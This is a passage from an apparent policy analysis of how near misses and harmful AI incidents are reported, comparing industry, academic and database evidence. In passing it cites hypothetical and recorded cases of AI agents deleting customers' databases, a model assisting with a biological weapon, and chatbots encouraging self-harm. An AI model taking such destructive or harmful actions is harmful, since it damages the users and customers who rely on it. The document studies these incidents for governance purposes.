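The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) supports a similar division for AI. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts that near misses can matter for safety but thinks voluntary channels usually suit them better. It argues that serious reports could get lost among trivial ones if a law defined incidents too broadly, and that companies would interpret a vague definition differently,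 so nobody could compare the results. It adds that companies might share fewer early warnings with one another if doing so could trigger a legal duty.

A broader duty would fall on the Forum's own members, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong. The worry about volume is well founded, since Anthropic had to sift millions of flagged transcripts to find a handful of serious runs.

The main counterargument is that some reports come too late if a company waits for harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that helps someone with a biological weapon. The developer can see the conversation but may never learn what the person did next. The paper would require a report before any harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and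 its result. Public health already has such a rule, under which countries must notify the World Health Organization of even one case of smallpox. International aviation rules also require no-blame investigations of near misses.

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding which events deserve international attention and tried them on ten incidents. One criterion, for near misses, is whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries. An exposed database on a platform for AI agents met it because the exposure did limited harm but could have done severe harm. This led to an "alert", a level below full escalation. But Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin under the same criteria, even though they label it a near miss.

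These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Forum objects to broad triggers, while Gomez and colleagues want a short list of specific ones. A law could require reports of a few kinds of dangerous events even when no harm has occurred, and leave other near misses to voluntary reporting. California's deception clause is a small step in that direction.

It is harder to settle whether companies would use the voluntary channels. The best-known success is an American aviation scheme that has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes the names of those who report, and the aviation regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The railways copied the scheme, also under NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers will resemble airlines, because competition discourages developers from sharing information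 and the AI industry has almost no unions to help run such programmes.

AI has few leading developers, which should make agreement easier. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a deal to share safety information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the deal has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. An agent that misread an instruction might count as a weakness, but the Forum's examples are mostly attacks and ways around safeguards.

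Companies can exploit how a mandatory reporting law defines a reportable incident. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies failed to report thefts even when the thief had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about breaches. If a law exempted near misses that a safeguard had stopped, a developer might be tempted to credit a safeguard when a server outage had prevented the harm.

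The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether near misses are safer to disclose

Companies have a legal reason to avoid writing about harm. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, offers this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* as an explanation for why companies have shared so little with it. Someone who sues for damages must establish a harm, and a company that has documented the harm may have to hand over that record. A frank account of what went wrong is the most useful record for both engineers and a claimant's lawyer.

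Near misses should be easier to share than harmful incidents because they give nobody a claim for damages, but a record of one can be used against the company later. If an agent nearly deletes one customer's database in February and deletes another's in March, the February report shows that the company knew about the problem, and the second customer's lawyers could argue that it should have acted. By this reasoning, disclosing a near miss carries little risk if the company has fixed the cause and much more if it hasn't, although outsiders most need to know about the unfixed ones.

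Fear of lawsuits affects incident reporting in other fields, but no study seems to have tested whether it does so among AI developers. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. They add that companies worried about litigation may deliberately keep fewer records.

McGregor observes that many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purpose without mentioning harm. McGregor also recommends that in-house lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could get the problem fixed but make the risk harder to judge later. An engineer who finds the requirement "ask for approval before bulk deletions" can't tell that a customer's data once survived only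 by luck. Since people tend to feel safer when an account leaves out what could have happened, legal caution could lead even unbiased reviewers to give a near miss less weight.

McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they have decades of experience collecting information about software vulnerabilities. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and set out a path to federal reporting.

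### What the public databases contain

Public databases accept near misses more readily than reporting laws do, but they don't provide a reliable count of them. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. It held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues examined it, with no separate total for near harms. It hosts labels from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group, that distinguish harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur. But Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all its records, so a count of CSET's labels would cover only part of the collection.

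The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, so about 37 per cent of the entries were hazards. Not all of these hazards are near misses, because the OECD's definition is broad enough to include a newly discovered flaw, a risky product and a narrow escape, which Wei and Heim would place at three different stages.

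How each database collects entries also affects its numbers. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it can count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions.

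*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public collection on AI agents, with 487 records up to September 2026. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took some action, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved real harm. Of the other 255, 239 were flaws that someone had responsibly disclosed or demonstrations by researchers, which reveal hazards but are not near misses. Only 16 were events outside such tests that did no recorded harm, of which 12 were attacks or attempted attacks and 4 were failures that no attacker had caused.

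Across the whole registry, 87 of the 92 failures that involved no attacker caused harm. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, only about 18 per cent of reported incidents did. If AI failures caused harm at the hospital's rate, 87 harmful failures would imply about 400 harmless ones, but the registry has 5. Nobody knows the true rate for AI, but it seems very unlikely that so few agent failures are harmless. Kumar and colleagues point out that people rarely report controls that worked.

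The 24 per cent figure also depends heavily on who publishes. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records. Without those records, the share that involved harm rises to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40 per cent. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for AI agents, warn against treating any of these figures as a failure rate.

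Such figures can't show how developers weight near misses either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event enters a public database only if someone detects it, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and discloses it, and the database then picks it up and accepts it as relevant. A near miss can be lost at any of these steps, however seriously the developer took it.

Suppose two developers each have 200 near misses and 5 harm events in a year. One spends a day investigating each near miss and barely looks at the harm events, and the other does the reverse. If neither publishes anything and the five harmed customers at each company complain to the press, the two developers will have identical public records.
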